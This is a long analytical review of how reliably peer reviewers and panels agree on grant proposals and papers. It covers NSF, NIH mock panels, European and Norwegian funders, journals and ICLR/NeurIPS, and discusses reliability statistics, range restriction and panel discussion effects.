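Cole, Cole and Simon selected 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Half had been funded and half rejected. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then collected new reviews by post, following the NSF's procedure. Both rounds averaged between three and four reviewers per proposal.

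The team had no second funding decision to compare with the first, so it ranked the 50 proposals in each field by mean score, once for each set of reviewers, and counted a "reversal" whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. This happened to about 25% of the proposals. In a 1981 article in Science, the team concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (Science News, 1981) brought the claim to a wider public.

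The "half" comes from comparing the reversal rate with chance. Two random rankings would put 50% of the proposals in opposite halves, so a rate of 25% is halfway between random and perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.50).

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that "reversal" made an ordinary result sound dramatic. The two sets of mean scores correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields, and counting the proposals that crossed the middle of the ranking added no information to those correlations. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 puts about 28% of proposals in opposite halves. This is close to the experiment's reversal rate of 25%, so the correlations and the reversal rate describe about the same level of agreement.

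The correlations follow from how much individual reviewers disagreed. In solid-state physics, where scores ran from 10 to 50, the variance between reviews of the same proposal was about 50, and the variance between proposals was about 24. (The online copy of Harnad's article has 243, which is almost certainly missing a decimal point, because it would imply a correlation of about 0.95.) The reliability of one review was therefore about 0.33. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of four reviews has a reliability of 0.66, close to the actual correlation of 0.62. Harnad concluded that the NSF could make its scores more consistent by using more reviewers.

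Harnad also doubted that anyone could infer decisions from the second set of scores. NSF program directors, the officials who chose what to fund, said they relied heavily on the reviewers' written comments. In economics, a panel also advised them, and the experiment did not repeat this step. A good program director might have reached the same decision from two different sets of reviews, in which case 25% is too high. But two program directors might also have disagreed about the same reviews, as two area chairs can at NeurIPS, and the experiment left out this disagreement.

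The new reviewers knew their scores would not count, and they scored about 7% lower than the original reviewers did. This has little effect on the result, because a uniform shift doesn't change a ranking. But it suggests that people review somewhat differently when no money depends on their scores, which is also a problem for most of the later experiments.

### Proposals decided by two panels

Hodgson (1997) compared the decisions of two Canadian funders on applications that researchers had sent to both. Guthrie and colleagues give the rate of agreement as 73%. Unlike the NSF experiment, this study compared real funding decisions. Some of the disagreement could reflect differences between the funders' priorities rather than between their reviewers.

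Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, and both panels reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's Research Council for Health. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.23. Guthrie and colleagues report that the panels agreed on 65–69% of verdicts. Scores were no more reliable after the panels' discussions than before.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council ran the closest equivalent to the NeurIPS experiments. Two independent panels considered the same 60 applications for early-career funding and agreed on 83% of them, the highest agreement rate of any grant experiment.

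These percentages are hard to compare without knowing how many applications each panel wanted to fund. The table shows what each percentage would be equivalent to if both panels had funded half of the applications, and if both had funded a quarter.

| Experiment | Same verdict | Kappa if panels fund half | Kappa if panels fund a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 1981 | 75% | 0.50 (actual split) | – |
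| Two Canadian funders, 1997 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Finland, 2012 | 65–69% | 0.30–0.38 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Australia | 83% | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Guthrie and colleagues mention a proposed standard of 80–90% agreement for funding decisions. At a very selective funder, two panels choosing at random would meet that standard.

The Australian panels were more consistent than the Finnish ones under any plausible assumption, but with about 60 applications in each experiment, the margin of error is around ten percentage points either way. The schemes also differed. A competition for early-career funding may depend more on the applicant's record than on the project plan, and later evidence suggests that reviewers agree more easily about applicants than about project plans.

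### Four mock panels at NIH

The most detailed experiment examined what happens in the meeting itself. NIH does not let researchers observe its review panels, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) assembled and filmed four of their own for *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for NIH and paid each $500. Three panels, with 10, 12 and 12 members, met at a hotel near Chicago's O'Hare airport, and a fourth, with 8 members, met by video. A retired NIH official who had organised such panels for years chose the applications, matched them to reviewers and served at all four meetings.

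The panels worked from the same pool of 25 applications for the R01, NIH's main grant for research projects. All the applications concerned cancer research and had recently gone through NIH's actual review. NIH had funded 16 on first submission. The other 9 were the original, rejected versions of applications that NIH funded after revision. Pier and colleagues replaced the names of all the researchers involved.

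Each panel followed the usual NIH procedure. Each application had three assigned reviewers, and the panel discussed those in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes each. Members score applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the final panel score is their average multiplied by 10, so it runs from 10 to 90.

Before the meetings, the reviewers hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 across all the assigned reviewers. The panels also disagreed about which applications deserved discussion, with an alpha of 0.20. For example, three panels received an application code-named Wu, and two of them dropped it without discussion. The third gave it a final score of 20, which put it at the top of Pier and colleagues' list of the 25 applications, ordered by average final score.

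Discussion then had opposite effects within and between panels.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Preliminary scores | Assigned reviewers after discussion | All members after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel (average) | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Members of the same panel ended up agreeing fairly closely. In each panel, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three assigned reviewers' scores shrank by about half or more. But different panels' final scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications (alpha = −0.05).

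The table exaggerates the decline in agreement between panels because its preliminary figures cover all 25 applications, while its final figures cover only those that panels discussed. The others never received a final score. In a footnote, Pier and colleagues give the preliminary agreement for the discussed applications alone. Between panels it was −0.01, so agreement was about zero both before and after discussion. Within panels it was −0.22, so the rise to 0.67 was even larger than the table shows.

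The size of the gaps between panels' scores is better evidence that discussion made the panels disagree more. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after, though this increase narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

All these figures come from an unusually strong set of applications. NIH's public database lists only funded projects, so Pier and colleagues could approach only researchers who had eventually won a grant. The sample therefore lacked very weak proposals, on which reviewers might easily agree, and this range restriction lowers alpha by itself.

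The panels also made no real funding decisions, so the reviewers knew that nobody would lose a grant because of a careless score. Still, 78% of those who answered a survey afterwards called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one, and Pier and colleagues thought from the videos that the reviewers took it seriously. Each reviewer had six applications, instead of the nine or ten that members of a standing NIH panel may receive, which should have helped them to agree.

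### How a panel settles on its own standard

NIH labels its scores with adjectives, such as "exceptional" for 1 and "outstanding" for 2, but deliberately lets reviewers decide what counts as outstanding. Pier and colleagues searched the transcripts for moments when panel members worked this out together, which they called "score calibration talk". They included any remark in which a reviewer justified a score or challenged someone else's. The title of their paper quotes one such challenge, which a panel member made just after hearing a reviewer's summary.

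An application code-named Molloy shows how a chair's remark about a score can change it. In each of two panels, the three assigned reviewers gave the application an average preliminary score of 3.0. One panel discussed it and gave it a final score of 30. In the other, all three reviewers moved to a 4 after the discussion. The chair then commented that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, but said nothing new about the science. One reviewer immediately changed to a 5, the other two followed, and the final score was 50.

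Elsewhere a panel member told a reviewer that his comments sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given. The reviewer listed the application's strengths and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness and resubmitted it. She asked whether he was "encouraging them with a four", and he agreed that he was. He was using the score partly to encourage the applicants, which another reviewer with the same opinion of the science might not have done.

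Pier and colleagues found 71 instances of score calibration talk, which took up only 31 minutes across all four meetings. Reviewers justified their own scores 56 times and challenged other people's 15 times. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.98, while justifying one's own score had almost no relationship with changes. Four panels are too few for this correlation to prove much, and Pier and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. The transcripts are more convincing, because they show reviewers changing a score seconds after a challenge.

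In some cases the panel may have been right to object, since a reviewer whose scores are too generous for their comments ought to change them. Such corrections would bring panels closer together if all panels used the same standard, but each panel works out its own. Across ten applications, Pier and colleagues found that the more the reviewers within panels converged, the further the panels' averages tended to move apart (a correlation of −0.61 between the two changes in range).

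Simple statistics may explain why discussion would widen the gap between panels. Averaging three independent scores cancels some of their errors. If two reviewers adopt the third's score, nothing cancels, and the panel's average varies as much as a single reviewer's score. The gap between panels would then grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In the experiment it grew by a factor of 1.8. The sample was small, so the match is this close partly by luck, but the increase is roughly what one would expect if discussion mostly replaced three opinions with one.

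NIH's voting procedure adds to the convergence. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud. The other members then vote privately, but are expected to say so if they score outside the announced range. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the other members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. The alpha of 0.67 within panels is therefore partly a product of these rules and doesn't show that 10 or 12 people independently reached the same conclusion.

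Reviewers can also converge without hearing any argument. In an experiment with 277 faculty members at US medical schools, organisers showed reviewers scores that supposedly came from other reviewers but were random. The reviewers changed their own scores in 47% of cases.

*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European fellowship programme, interprets earlier research on panels as showing that discussion reduces disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable, which matches the Finnish and mock NIH results. The evidence from computer science is more mixed. Discussion barely changed agreement between the NeurIPS committees but brought the two ESA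 committees closer together, possibly because ESA's detailed instructions had given them more of a common standard to begin with.

Panel discussion may have other benefits, such as catching a fatal flaw that the assigned reviewers missed or giving applicants more useful feedback. But a funder can't tell from a panel's agreement at the end of a meeting whether a different panel would have reached the same conclusion. In a presentation to NIH, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) suggested making chairs and officials aware of how panels form their own norms, so that they could hold reviewers more closely to the official scale.

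### From weaknesses to scores

In 2018 the same team published a second analysis of the mock panels, this time counting 43 reviewers. The team focused on the written critiques and preliminary scores, not the meetings. NIH reviewers list an application's strengths and weaknesses, so the team could compare these lists with the scores.

The intraclass correlation of the scores was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The analysis used only 83 scores, two to four for each application. The first paper's alpha of 0.08 falls within the interval, so the two results are compatible, and "no agreement" is best read as "very little agreement". Even if the correlation were 0.14, the average of three reviews would have a reliability of only 0.33.

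The critiques showed where the disagreement came from. Individual reviewers gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses. But one of the researchers says in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that there was "really no consistency" in how different people turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could find the same number of weaknesses in an application, and one might call it excellent while the other called it mediocre.

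The reviewers also disagreed in their written evaluations. Without that disagreement, a funder could solve much of the problem by correcting each reviewer's scores for severity. But getting reviewers to convert weaknesses into points in the same way would not help much if they found different numbers of weaknesses. Counting weaknesses is also a crude measure, because one fatal flaw matters more than five small ones.

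### Forty-eight proposals with 26 reviews each

The mock panels had few reviews per application, so their estimates were imprecise. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) had far more, with an average of 26 per proposal. It reused data from an experiment on racial and gender bias, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three R01 proposals from a set of 48 covering 12 areas of biomedical science. The reviewers worked alone and never met, and each acted as primary reviewer, the person with the most responsibility for evaluating a proposal.

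Because so many reviews overlapped, Forscher and colleagues could divide the variation in scores into three parts. Differences between proposals accounted for very little of it, and differences in severity between reviewers accounted for some. The remainder, which combines pattern noise and occasion noise, was by far the largest part.

The average of three reviews had a reliability of about 0.2 for overall impact, the score that matters most for funding. Forscher and colleagues considered 0.5 a reasonable minimum for choosing grants, and calculated that reaching it would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single review, the same as the alpha in the mock panels. A proposal would need about 36 reviewers to reach 0.75, the common threshold for "good" reliability.

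The two experiments' results match closely, which is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both are limited by having to start from projects that NIH eventually funded. For half of their projects, Forscher and colleagues used the original, rejected versions. Reliability would probably be higher in a full set of applications. It might also differ after a discussion, which their experiment did not include. But Forscher and colleagues think that primary reviewers may put in more effort than the others, which would make real reviews less reliable than those in the experiment.

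Reliability varied between the criteria that NIH asked reviewers to score. Reviewers agreed least about significance, or how important the research would be if it succeeded. Ranking proposals by significance with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers. If the exact scores mattered too, differences in how harshly reviewers scored would count as errors, and it would take 21. These numbers are close, so correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would not have helped much.

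Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, the scientist who would lead the project. With three reviews per proposal, rankings on this criterion had a reliability of 0.35, so about six reviews would be enough to reach 0.5. This was the study's best result, but it is still poor, and the higher agreement is no reason to trust the scores more. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agree because they can count an investigator's publications and previous grants. Two people who count the same list will get similar totals, whether or not the totals predict good research.

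Relying on track records could also do harm. Scientists who already have grants can publish more, which helps them get the next grant, and Forscher and colleagues warn of a winner-take-all system that rewards people for producing large numbers of papers and proposals. A funder could easily raise agreement among reviewers by giving more weight to the investigator's track record, but it might then select worse projects.

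Reviewers of the same proposal did not use similar language either. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, including praise such as "outstanding", criticism such as "questionable", and terms for ability or achievement. Even in the most reliable category, it would have taken 86 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.5. Each reviewer tended to use the same kinds of words for every proposal they read. Word counts ignore context, though, and two reviewers can make the same criticism in different words, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement than the scores.

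### Reviewers compared with themselves

Some of the variation that Forscher and colleagues could not explain may come from reviewers who would judge the same proposal differently on another day. Schmaling and Gallo (2024) found no earlier measurements of this in grant review, so they made their own in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*.

Schmaling and Gallo recruited 605 scientists who had recently served on NIH-style panels, about ten each on average over the previous five years. The participants read summaries like those a primary reviewer presents to a panel, rather than full proposals. Each summary gave an overall evaluation and a list of strengths and weaknesses, and participants scored it as if they were ordinary panel members. Everyone scored one summary that described a proposal with no weaknesses and a second chosen at random from versions with weaknesses in the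 scientific approach, the investigator or both.

Because many people read nearly identical text (some versions differed only in the investigator's gender), this experiment isolates how people turn a list of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Participants agreed reasonably well on the score for a flawless proposal, but much less on how much weaknesses should change it. For the flawless proposal, 55% chose the same overall score, a 2. When both the approach and the investigator had weaknesses, the most common score was a 5, but only 29% chose it, and the standard deviation rose from 0.93 to 1.35.

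In an earlier paper in *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) used mock comments of the same kind to look for the reason. The risks in a proposal predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. Reviewers' risk tolerance did not predict their scores, but their general leniency in scoring did. This supports the 2018 analysis of the mock panels, in which each reviewer converted weaknesses into points at their own rate.

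Two weeks later, 83 of the participants scored the same two summaries again. Schmaling and Gallo removed the numbers from the scale and left only the adjectives, to make the first answers harder to remember. The intraclass correlation between the first and second overall scores was 0.61 for the flawless proposal and 0.62 for the one with both kinds of weakness. It was 0.53 when only the investigator had weaknesses, and 0.00 when only the approach did.

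Each of these correlations is for a single summary, so unlike the reliabilities in the other experiments, it isn't affected by differences between proposals. It gives the share of the disagreement between reviewers that remained two weeks later. At a correlation of 0.6, about 60% of the variation came from stable differences, such as one reviewer being harsher than another, and about 40% was occasion noise, meaning that reviewers departed from their own earlier scores. For the proposal with both kinds of weakness, this works out to a typical change of roughly one point on the nine-point scale.

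The 0.00 comes from only 26 people, and the true value could be nearly 0.4. The average correlation across all six scores that participants gave ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, depending on the summary. Schmaling and Gallo describe the scores as generally consistent over the two weeks. That seems generous, because by the standards they adopt, values up to 0.40 are poor and values up to 0.59 are only fair.

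Real reviewers might be more or less consistent with their own earlier judgments than these participants were. A scientist who has spent hours on a proposal may hold a firmer opinion than someone who has read a short summary online. But the summaries told participants what the strengths and weaknesses were, while someone rereading a full proposal has to find them again and could easily notice a different problem.

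## Agreement in the records of ordinary review

Few conferences or funders are willing to review every submission twice, but nearly all of them collect several reviews of each one. The records of these reviews show how closely individual reviewers agree, though they can't show directly whether a second committee would have made the same decision. They cover far more submissions than any experiment, and the reviewers knew that their scores would count towards a real decision.

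The basic calculation compares how much scores vary between submissions with how much they vary within a submission. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) examined 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, whose outside reviewers score proposals from 0 to 100. The scores had a variance of about 243. Two reviews of the same proposal differed less than two reviews of different proposals, and the size of the gap implies that about 63 of the 243 came from differences between proposals and 180 from everything else. The reliability of a single review is therefore 63/243, or 0.26. If the scores followed a bell curve, two reviews of the same proposal would be about 15 points apart on average, and two reviews of different proposals about 18.

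Dividing the 180 further requires reviewers who each score many submissions. The Austrian fund used more than 18,000 reviewers for about 24,000 reviews, and most of them reviewed a single proposal, so the harsh reviewers can't be identified from its records. The four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied used fewer reviewers, who averaged more than 20 reviews each, so each reviewer's severity can be measured.

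### Journals

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on journals, combining 48 studies that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40). Kappa averaged 0.17 in the studies that reported it, usually for reviewers' recommendations.

The second figure is not far from the first, though it looks much worse. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.26 and each recommends half of the manuscripts, their kappa will be about 0.17. The NeurIPS figure of about 0.33 is naturally higher, because it compares whole committees.

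The average of 0.34 may be too high for a typical journal. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies much more weight than small ones, the average fell to 0.23, because the large studies had found less agreement. They suspect publication bias, with studies that find low agreement going unpublished unless their samples are large. Studies that didn't describe the rating scale, a sign of careless work, also reported more agreement. Sample size and whether a study described its scale together accounted for 87% of the variation between studies.

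The pattern could also arise without publication bias, because small studies may often come from small, specialised venues whose reviewers share more standards, as they seem to have done at ESA. One technical choice also pulls the averages down. Of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34, 35 were intraclass correlations and nine were ordinary correlations. Bornmann and colleagues took the square roots of the intraclass correlations, averaged them with the ordinary correlations, and squared the result. But an ordinary correlation between two reviewers already estimates single-review reliability, so it needed a square root too, and omitting that step made the average too low. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 is probably the most precise estimate possible from this literature.

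Nothing else they tested made a detectable difference, including the field, the decade, whether reviewers read full papers or only abstracts, and whether the journal hid authors' names from reviewers. However, only three of the coefficients came from journals known to hide names.

### Research funders in Austria and Norway

Averaging reviews helps funders, but they seldom have many per proposal. The Austrian fund collected an average of 2.82, which gave the mean score a reliability of 0.50. Single reviews were least reliable in the biosciences, at 0.18, and most reliable in the humanities, at 0.32. Mutz and colleagues suggest three or four reviewers per proposal in the biosciences. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four would raise the reliability of the mean only to 0.47.

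Looking separately at the variation between proposals may help explain why reviewers agree best in the humanities. Mutz and colleagues fitted a model that allows the spread of scores to vary between fields, so its reliabilities differ slightly from the simple ones above.

| Field (Austria) | Variance between proposals | Remaining variance | Single-review reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 81 | 157 | 0.34 |
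| Social sciences | 71 | 243 | 0.23 |
| Natural sciences | 36 | 134 | 0.21 |

Reviewers in the humanities disagreed slightly more in absolute terms than those in the natural sciences, but their scores were more reliable because the proposals differed much more. Reliability was almost the same in the social sciences as in the natural sciences, because social scientists disagreed more but the proposals they reviewed also varied more.

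The Norwegian study is much larger than the Austrian one. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from 2013 to 2024, all on a scale from 1 to 7. They published it as a registered report, meaning that a journal approved their predictions and analysis plan before they ran the analysis, which makes it much harder to pick out the most striking result. They excluded incomplete records and reviews that had no second review of the same type to compare with, and analysed the remaining 89,284 reviews.

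| Funder (Norway) | Reviews per application | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the mean | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

These figures are close to the Austrian ones, although the funders differ in size, subject and procedure. All four would need roughly two to three times as many reviewers to reach the usual threshold for good reliability.

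The study mainly aimed to find out what makes reviewers disagree. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between each reviewer's score and the application's average score. Overall, this distance was 0.57 points. Of their 15 predictions about it, four were right, seven were not supported by a statistically significant effect, and four were contradicted by one. With so many reviews, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so an effect's size matters more than its significance.

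| Comparison | Difference in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Outside subject experts, compared with panel members who review in depth | +15% |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | +13% |
| Ten years later | −12% |
| Panel members who review in depth, compared with other panel members | −6% |
| All reviewers of one gender, compared with an even split | −2% |
| Larger grant requests, or more young reviewers | None detectable |

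The humanities result matches the middle column of the Austrian table, although it seems to contradict the Austrian study. In both countries, humanities reviewers were further apart in absolute terms than natural science reviewers.

The result for experts was the biggest surprise, since Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that experts would agree more. They suggest that experts notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, and may receive the most complex applications. Some or all of the effect could instead come from how disagreement was measured. Each score is compared with an average that includes it, so the distance between them depends on the number of reviewers. Going from two reviewers to three increases that distance by about 15%, even if the reviewers are as far apart as before. The analysis did not include the number of reviewers as an explanatory variable, so experts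 would appear to agree less if applications tended to have more outside experts than panel reviewers of the same type.

Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% was unexplained. Most of the remaining 17.6% came from differences between funders, but this share almost vanished without the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from ambiguity in applications and from how particular reviewers read particular applications.

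The conclusion is probably right, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. Even if every reviewer were equally accurate, some scores would be further from the average by chance, and the leftover share includes this chance variation. When an application has only two reviewers, their scores are always equally far from the average of the two, which inflates the share attributed to applications. A simpler test by Hesselberg and colleagues is more convincing. They rescaled the scores so that no reviewer was harsher or more lenient than any other, and disagreement fell by only 1.5%, so a funder that corrected perfectly for severity would gain very little.

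### Estimating conference decisions from public reviews

Huang tried to work out what the reliability of review scores implies about decisions, which are what authors care about. The study used the public records of ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), another large machine-learning conference, which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

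The method first uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers, allowing for ICLR's several changes to its rating scale. A second model estimates how likely the conference was to accept a paper with a given average score. Finally, a computer simulates two new sets of reviewers for each paper, applies the acceptance rule to both, and counts how often the decisions differ. With ICLR's typical number of reviewers per paper (three until 2020 and four from 2021), the simulated decisions differed on 20–25% of papers.

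Huang's estimates imply a kappa of around 0.5, compared with about 0.3 in the NeurIPS experiments, although the rates of disagreement are almost the same. Kappa is higher at ICLR because more disagreement would be expected by chance. ICLR accepted between 31% and 43% of the papers on which it reached a decision, and at those rates two committees choosing at random would disagree on 43–49% of papers.

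Huang's own check suggests that the method underestimates disagreement, although ICLR may also be more consistent. Adjusted to the acceptance rate of NeurIPS 2021, the simulation gives a disagreement rate of 24.0% with three reviewers per committee and 21.9% with four. The NeurIPS experiment found 26.6% among papers that reached a decision. NeurIPS papers usually had four reviewers, and the gap for four is too large to be chance, though the gap for three could be.

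One reason is that the simulated area chairs are too predictable. They accept every paper whose estimated chance of acceptance is at least 50%, whereas real ones sometimes accept a paper with weak scores or reject one with strong scores. When Huang instead had the simulation accept each paper at random with its estimated chance, disagreement in the four-reviewer simulation rose to 25.7%, close to the experiment's figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated committees' average scores also correlated too well, at 0.67 compared with 0.59 in the experiment, and area chairs' decisions don't affect that correlation.

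Discussion between reviewers could explain the difference. The public records contain only final scores, which reviewers may have changed after reading each other's reviews. If those changes brought the scores closer together, the model treats the added agreement as evidence about the paper.

Discussion among reviewers can make their scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose independent reviews have a reliability of 0.26 and each committee has four reviewers. The average scores of two committees will then correlate at 0.58. Suppose every reviewer then moves 10% of the way towards their committee's average after a discussion. The averages stay the same, so the two committees agree no better than before. But someone who sees only the final scores will calculate a single-review reliability of 0.33 and predict a correlation of 0.66 between committees.

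These numbers are very close to the gap that Huang found, and the assumed shift is realistic. Huang cites Kargaran and colleagues, who found that disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by 9–10% after authors replied. Some of the gap could still come from differences between the two conferences. Any record that keeps only the scores from after a discussion has the same problem, which always makes review look more consistent than it is.

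The check is also better at ruling out very reliable reviewers than very unreliable ones. When Huang set single-review reliability to 0.7, the simulation gave 11.5% disagreement, far below the experiment's rate. Setting it to 0.2 gave 25.6%, which fits the experiment well.

Huang also checked whether disagreement rose over the years, as annual submissions to ICLR grew from 489 to 11,663. With two reviewers per committee in every year, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But this estimate excludes withdrawn papers, whose share rose from zero in the 2017 records to 25% in 2025. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate, as it did at NeurIPS. With withdrawn papers included, the rise was 0.21 points a year and could easily be chance. There was also no clear trend with the number of reviewers ICLR actually used.

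Nine yearly figures are too few to rule out a slow change. Huang also calls the analysis exploratory, having written the plan after starting to fit the models. Still, the lack of a clear trend is consistent with the comparison between NeurIPS 2014 and 2021.

### Range restriction

The main objection to low reliability figures is that many of them come from submissions that were all fairly good. Suppose a funder's proposals fall into five equal groups, which deserve about 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 points out of 100. Within each group, the proposals differ by only a couple of points (a variance of 4). Reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100) on every proposal.

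Across all the proposals, the variance in the scores they deserve is 204, so the reliability of one review is 204/304, or 0.67. In the top fifth, that variance is only 4, so the reliability is 4/104, or 0.04. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, but with errors of ten points they can't detect differences of two.

Range restriction affects some of the most pessimistic results. Schmaling and Gallo note that several studies of grant review used only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. They also note that a reanalysis of two sets covering the full range of applications found reliabilities of about 0.6 for the combined scores of several reviewers. In one set, a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, a single review had a reliability of 0.34 and the average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.61. The same scores had a reliability of zero within any group of top-scoring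 applications smaller than about two-thirds of the sample.

The zero in the reanalysis exaggerates the problem, however, because the same scores were used to select the top applications and to measure agreement about them. An application with one mediocre score gets into the top group only if its other scores are very high, so low scores in that group tend to accompany high ones, which hides real agreement. If scores follow bell curves, a single review has a reliability of 0.34, and a funder selects the top fifth by the average of three reviews, then the original scores of the selected applications would show no agreement. New reviews of the same applications would have a reliability of about 0.21. The mock NIH panels did use new reviewers, and their applications were also unusually strong. Their alpha was lower, at 0.08, but with only 25 applications the difference could be due to chance.

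This evidence refutes the claim that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. But a reliability of 0.34 for one review is only a little better than the Norwegian and Austrian figures, which came from broad sets of applications, not just the best. Range restriction can't explain most of the disagreement there, although a narrow spread of scores does contribute at the Foundation Dam.

Rejecting the weakest half of the applications is easy, but that is little help to a selective funder, which has to choose among the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that NIH and other agencies typically fund only the top 10% to 20% of applications, and that panels are poor at ranking applications in that range.

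NIH tells reviewers to score each application against the whole range of possible applications, so it arguably never asked them to make such fine distinctions. Reviewers might do better if they compared only the best applications. That is worth testing, but until someone shows that it works, low reliability near the funding line describes current decisions well.

### High agreement in the Marie Curie programme

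The European Union's Marie Curie Actions, which fund research training and fellowships, appear to be an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by Pina, Hren and Marušić, covers 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three reviewers independently scored each proposal from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a final score. Before the meeting, a typical proposal's scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points, and the intraclass correlation was 0.67. Guthrie and colleagues contrast the programme with the low reliability of single reviews elsewhere.

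These figures are probably not directly comparable. The study does not state whether 0.67 applies to one review or to the average of three, but its other results strongly suggest the average. When two reviewers scored the same proposal on the same criterion, such as scientific quality or likely impact, their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If all the criteria are weighted equally, the published correlations between them imply a correlation of about 0.40 between two reviewers' total scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such reviews has a reliability of 0.67. A single Marie Curie review would then be more reliable than one at the Norwegian funders, but by much less than the 0.67 suggests.

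The 5.4 points are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most proposals scored within a fairly small part of the scale. Final scores averaged 79.8, with a standard deviation of 11. Reviewers could give similar scores without agreeing about which proposals were best, as at the Foundation Dam.

*A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, which follows the programme to 2018, gives success rates of about 15% for individual fellowships and under 10% for training networks. Because the programme is so competitive and scores near the top are close together, a few points can easily decide whether a proposal gets funded.

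The separate criteria added limited information. One reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, much more strongly than different reviewers' scores on the same criterion. Pina and colleagues infer that reviewers formed an overall impression and scored each criterion to match. The meetings also changed the scores little. Final scores correlated at 0.96 with the averages from before the meetings and differed from them by 10 points or more for only 1.5% of proposals.

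By the study's definition, reviewers in the programme clearly disagreed about 22% of proposals in economics, social sciences and the humanities, and 11% in the life sciences. They also disagreed more about proposals with low scores. That seems to conflict with the evidence from ESA that committees agree most about weak papers, but reviewers have little room to disagree about a proposal that averages 95 on a scale that ends at 100.

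### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think that funders and journals shouldn't want much more agreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who regarded too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers so similar that some were redundant. They also cite Liv Langfeldt's argument that low agreement may show that a panel is highly competent, because its members represent many views of what makes research valuable. For example, a statistician and a biologist may score the same proposal very differently, and each may be right about the part they understand.

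Expertise affects how reviewers score. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examined 725 biomedical applications, each reviewed independently by two people who also rated their own expertise in the topic. Those who considered themselves more expert gave harsher scores. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had found the same in an experiment that hid the applicants' names, and suggested that experts notice more weaknesses. If two experts notice different weaknesses, their disagreement contains information that two less knowledgeable reviewers would have missed.

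If reviewers disagree mainly because each one covers a different part of the proposal, then two committees with the same mix of expertise should agree with each other more than their individual members do, even after allowing for averaging. There is little sign of this. In the solid-state physics part of the NSF experiment, the two sets of reviewers agreed slightly less than expected from the disagreement between individuals. In Huang's comparison with NeurIPS, committees also agreed less than expected from the individual scores.

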